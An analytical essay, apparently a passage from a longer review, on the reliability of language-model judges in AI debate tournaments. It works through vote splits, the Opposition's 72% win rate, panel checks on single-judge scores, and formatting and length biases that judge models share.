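Prasad and Nguyen had six judges decide 60 debates but based none of their main findings on the verdicts. The judges were two copies each of three language models. Prasad and Nguyen would have preferred human experts but could not afford several for every debate, so they compared candidate models with human experts on six sample debates and chose three.

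Six debates are too few for choosing a judge. A model that guessed at random would have an 11% chance of matching the experts on at least five of them. With eight such models as candidates, the chance that at least one would do so is 60%. Prasad and Nguyen also report that a panel was significantly more reliable than a single model in this trial. That is hard to establish with six debates, and it fits poorly with what happened next.

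The six votes divided like this:

| Split | Debates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 6–0 | 23 | 38.3% |
| 5–1 | 11 | 18.3% |
| 4–2 | 19 | 31.7% |
| 3–3 | 7 | 11.7% |

Six judges make 15 pairs. All 15 agree when the verdict is unanimous, 10 in a 5–1 split, 7 in a 4–2 split and 6 in a 3–3 split. Averaged over the 60 debates, two judges agreed exactly 70% of the time. Mazur's judges might agree about as often if they had to choose a winner. In the invented example above, two judges who tossed a coin instead of calling a tie would agree on 71% of matchups. Prasad and Nguyen's jury may look worse than Mazur's partly because its instructions did not allow ties.

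Prasad and Nguyen mention that identical debates received different verdicts, and the vote splits also give a minimum for how often this happened. If both copies of each model always voted alike, the votes could only divide 6–0 or 4–2. But 18 of the 60 debates (30%) split 5–1 or 3–3, so in each of those, at least one model's two copies named different winners.

By the same reasoning, the published totals imply that copies of one model agreed with each other between 61% and 90% of the time, and that judges on different models agreed between 65% and 72% of the time. These ranges leave open how much the choice of model mattered. If the true figure for copies is near 90%, the three models really did judge differently. If it is near 70%, most of the disagreement was random, and asking one model several times would have produced nearly as much of it as asking three. Anyone who runs a jury with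 copies should report the two kinds of agreement separately, since this takes no extra work and shows whether mixing models changed anything.

Prasad and Nguyen found that agreement varied with the topic. The jury split on 80% of the debates about limiting individual shareholdings in social media companies, and on 50% of those about whether governments should move from running space activities to regulating them. They call the first topic the most contentious and the second simpler. But with about ten debates per motion, the difference is only about three split debates, which could easily be chance.

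### Why the Opposition won 43 of 60 debates

The Opposition, which argued against the motion, won 71.7% of the debates. If the sides had been equally likely to win, a result this lopsided would occur about once in a thousand tournaments. The tie-breaking rule, summed confidence, cannot explain the imbalance because it decided only the seven debates that split 3–3, and the Opposition won at least 36 of the other 53. Differences in debating skill can't explain much of it either, because nearly every model argued each side six times.

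The debate format is a likely source of bias. GPT-4 usually chose the team that spoke last in the *Debatrix* tournament debates. In a hobby tournament between models, judges drawn from the competitors also favoured the last speaker. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* compared turn-based debates with simultaneous ones and reports a significant bias towards the second debater in the turn-based format. This preference is not necessarily irrational, but it is unfair if one side always speaks last.

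But in Prasad and Nguyen's debates, both sides wrote each speech at the same time. When a model wrote its final speech, it had seen the opponent's opening and rebuttal but not the opponent's final speech, so the Opposition had no more information than the Proposition. The order could have helped the Opposition only because the judges' instructions listed its speech second in each round, so the judges probably read it last.

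Bias in the judges could also produce the result, even if only one of the three models were biased. Suppose both copies of one model always vote for the Opposition, while each of the other two models picks a side at random and its copies agree. The Proposition then wins only when both of the other models favour it, so the Opposition wins 75% of the time. A mild bias in all three models would have the same effect. Prasad and Nguyen had already noticed in their trial that some models consistently favoured one side. Counting each judge's votes for the Opposition would show which of these happened.

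The motions are a third possible cause of the Opposition's advantage. Prasad and Nguyen adapted them from a world championship for school debaters and, to make the motions fair, added explicit burdens of proof for both sides. Four of the six propose a detailed new rule. One would let voters recall a state governor if 20% of registered voters signed a petition within 90 days. Another would cap any individual's voting rights in a large social media platform at 15%. The Proposition has to defend every number, while the Opposition only needs to find one that looks arbitrary. The Opening Opposition usually won the tournament debates in *Debatrix*, which suggests that this kind of advantage can also exist under human judges, though those debates had a different format.

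The judges' instructions may have made this worse. They require judges to be highly sceptical of causal claims, to demand clear evidence of a mechanism, and to hold both sides to the same standard. But a side that proposes a new rule has to predict its effects, and the Opposition can often win by doubting that prediction. All six judges read these instructions, so if the wording was at fault, replacing DeepSeek with a Claude model would have changed little.

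Prasad and Nguyen say the advantage persisted across topics and pairs of models. This makes one badly worded motion a less likely explanation than something common to all the debates, such as the judges, their instructions, the reading order or the general difficulty of arguing for change. The evidence doesn't establish much more than that, but some fairly easy tests could.

Neither side's speech answers the other's speech from the same round, so an experimenter can swap the order within each round without making the transcript confusing. If the Opposition's share of wins drops when its speeches come first, the judges were responding to speaking order. If it doesn't, the experimenter can rewrite the motions so that the Proposition defends the status quo. If the advantage stays with the side defending the status quo, it comes from the content of the motions or from judges who find caution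 more persuasive. Telling those two apart would probably require people to judge some of the debates.

Running each debate twice with the sides exchanged, as Mazur does, would have kept the Opposition's advantage from distorting the ranking, but it would not have identified the cause of that advantage. It would also have produced more draws, in which each debater wins once. If a debater has a strength of 1 over its opponent in the Bradley-Terry model, and the Opposition has the advantage of 0.93 that its 43 wins imply, the stronger debater wins 87% of the time as the Opposition but only 52% as the Proposition. It wins both debates 45% of the time, loses both 6% of the time, and draws the remaining 49%. Without the Opposition's advantage, only 39% of pairs would be draws.

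Prasad and Nguyen needed no verdicts to test whether models are overconfident about winning debates. They had each model debate a copy of itself, so each copy had an even chance on average, whoever judges would have picked. The copies' average confidence should therefore have been 50%, but it rose from 64.1% after the opening speech to 75.2% after the last.

### Three judges for twenty answers

Researchers also use a small panel to check a larger set of results from one judge. *From Debate to Deliberation* (Prakash, 2026) describes a system in which four copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash with different roles work through a problem in structured stages and produce a recommendation along with any remaining objections. Prakash compared it with an unstructured debate among four copies, a single copy working alone, and two methods that generate several answers and pick one. A newer Gemini model scored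 the final answers from 1 to 10 without being told which system had written them. The judge saw only these answers, not the discussions behind them, so the study did not test debate judging, but it does show how a panel can check a single judge's results.

Prakash had GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 score 20 of the answers as well, four from each system.

| System | Gemini | GPT-4o | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
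| Four answers, a judge picks one | 9.24 | 8.73 | 8.66 |
| Single copy | 9.12 | 8.73 | 8.50 |
| Structured deliberation | 8.57 | 8.27 | 8.12 |
| One model, several reasoning paths | 8.50 | 8.75 | 7.62 |
| Unstructured debate | 6.97 | 8.06 | 7.54 |

Gemini's scores correlated with Claude's at 0.817 and with GPT-4o's at 0.592. With 20 answers, the 95% confidence intervals are about 0.59 to 0.93 and 0.20 to 0.82, so the difference could be due to chance.

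All three judges ranked unstructured debate last. Prakash cares most about how it compares with structured deliberation, which Gemini scored 1.60 points higher, Claude 0.58 and GPT-4o only 0.21. Three judges ordering two systems at random would all put the first one ahead one time in eight, so agreement on the order alone is modest support. Prakash also says that the rankings remained stable, with the single copy and the four-answer method scoring highest, but GPT-4o gave its highest score to the method with several reasoning paths. Prakash calls Gemini the most generous judge, with a mean of 8.48, but the scores listed for GPT-4o average 8.51.

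Prakash concludes that the check rules out single-judge bias as an explanation for the main result. This is roughly right, though a little strong given only four answers per system. Self-preference is also a minor concern, because Gemini wrote the answers in every condition. But Prakash suspects that judge models may prefer an answer written by one copy to one assembled from several contributions, because it is more coherent. In the full set of 45 tasks, the single copy scored higher than structured deliberation, 8.84 to 8.24. If Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude all have this preference, they would all rank the single copy higher, as they did in the smaller check, so their agreement doesn't show whether its answers were better or only more coherent.

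### The same agreement with 92% or 50% accuracy

Two judges can agree often without being accurate. Suppose they name the same winner 85% of the time, as Mazur's do when both name a clear one. If they are equally accurate and err independently, each must be right about 92% of the time, because 0.92² + 0.08² is about 0.85. But two judges who ignore the arguments and independently pick the side with tidier formatting 92% of the time would also agree on about 85% of debates. If formatting is unrelated to who argued better, they are right only half the time. Adding a third judge with the same habit would not reveal the problem, because the level of agreement would stay the same.

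This example isn't far-fetched. In another paper called *Judging the Judges*, Soumik tested five judge models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on ordinary answers. All five had a bias towards certain styles, mostly towards text formatted with headings and bullet points over plain prose. Its size ranged from 0.10 to 0.76 depending on the model, while the bias towards a position was at most 0.04. (The position figure looks very small next to Mazur's 45%, but Mazur used stories that were almost identical and counted every switch, including those that favoured neither position overall.)

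Soumik found that the judges differed on length. The Llama model and both Gemini models preferred longer answers, Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o showed almost no preference. A mixed panel would reveal this bias to anyone who examined its split verdicts, because Claude and Gemini would disagree when one debater wrote much more than the other. The preference for formatting would produce no such disagreement. A contest organiser who looked only at where the judges differed would therefore notice the length bias but miss the formatting bias, which was larger.

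Agreement is much better at revealing random errors and outlier judges. If a judge changes its verdict when it rereads the same transcript, some of its verdicts must be wrong, and no answer key is needed to show this. At least one model changed its verdict in at least 30% of Prasad and Nguyen's debates. If two judges agree with each other 85% of the time but with a third only 50%, the third deserves a closer look. GPT-6 Luna would probably have stood out this way in Han and Kim's study, even without human votes. But an outlier may be right. All six models in the DS@GT study approved a response that argued for the wrong side, so a seventh judge that noticed the mistake would have looked like the outlier.

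To find an error that all the judges share, an organiser has to change something that shouldn't matter and see whether the judges change their verdicts in the same way. For example, the organiser could take a debate between two copies of the same model and add headings and bullet points to one side's speeches, then to the other's instead. If the whole panel favours whichever side has the formatting, the organiser has found a shared bias without asking anyone who really won. The 180 debates in which Prasad and Nguyen had models argue against themselves would suit this test well, since neither side has the stronger debater. However, the method only finds biases that somebody has thought to test.

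The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) uses human judges instead of a panel of models in its Debate Arena, where models debate in English, Chinese, Arabic and Korean. According to Hugging Face's *Letting Large Models Debate* (2024), debating experts assess the models' logic, depth of argument and language, and audience members vote. BAAI uses both groups because it worries that audience votes reward style. Soumik's results raise the same concern about judge models.

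Using experts slowed BAAI down. When it announced the arena, it had run a few hundred matches and one model was already winning far more often than the rest, but BAAI was waiting for more expert reviews before publishing detailed findings. Judge models could evaluate as many debates within a day, but the organiser would not know which verdicts an expert would reject.
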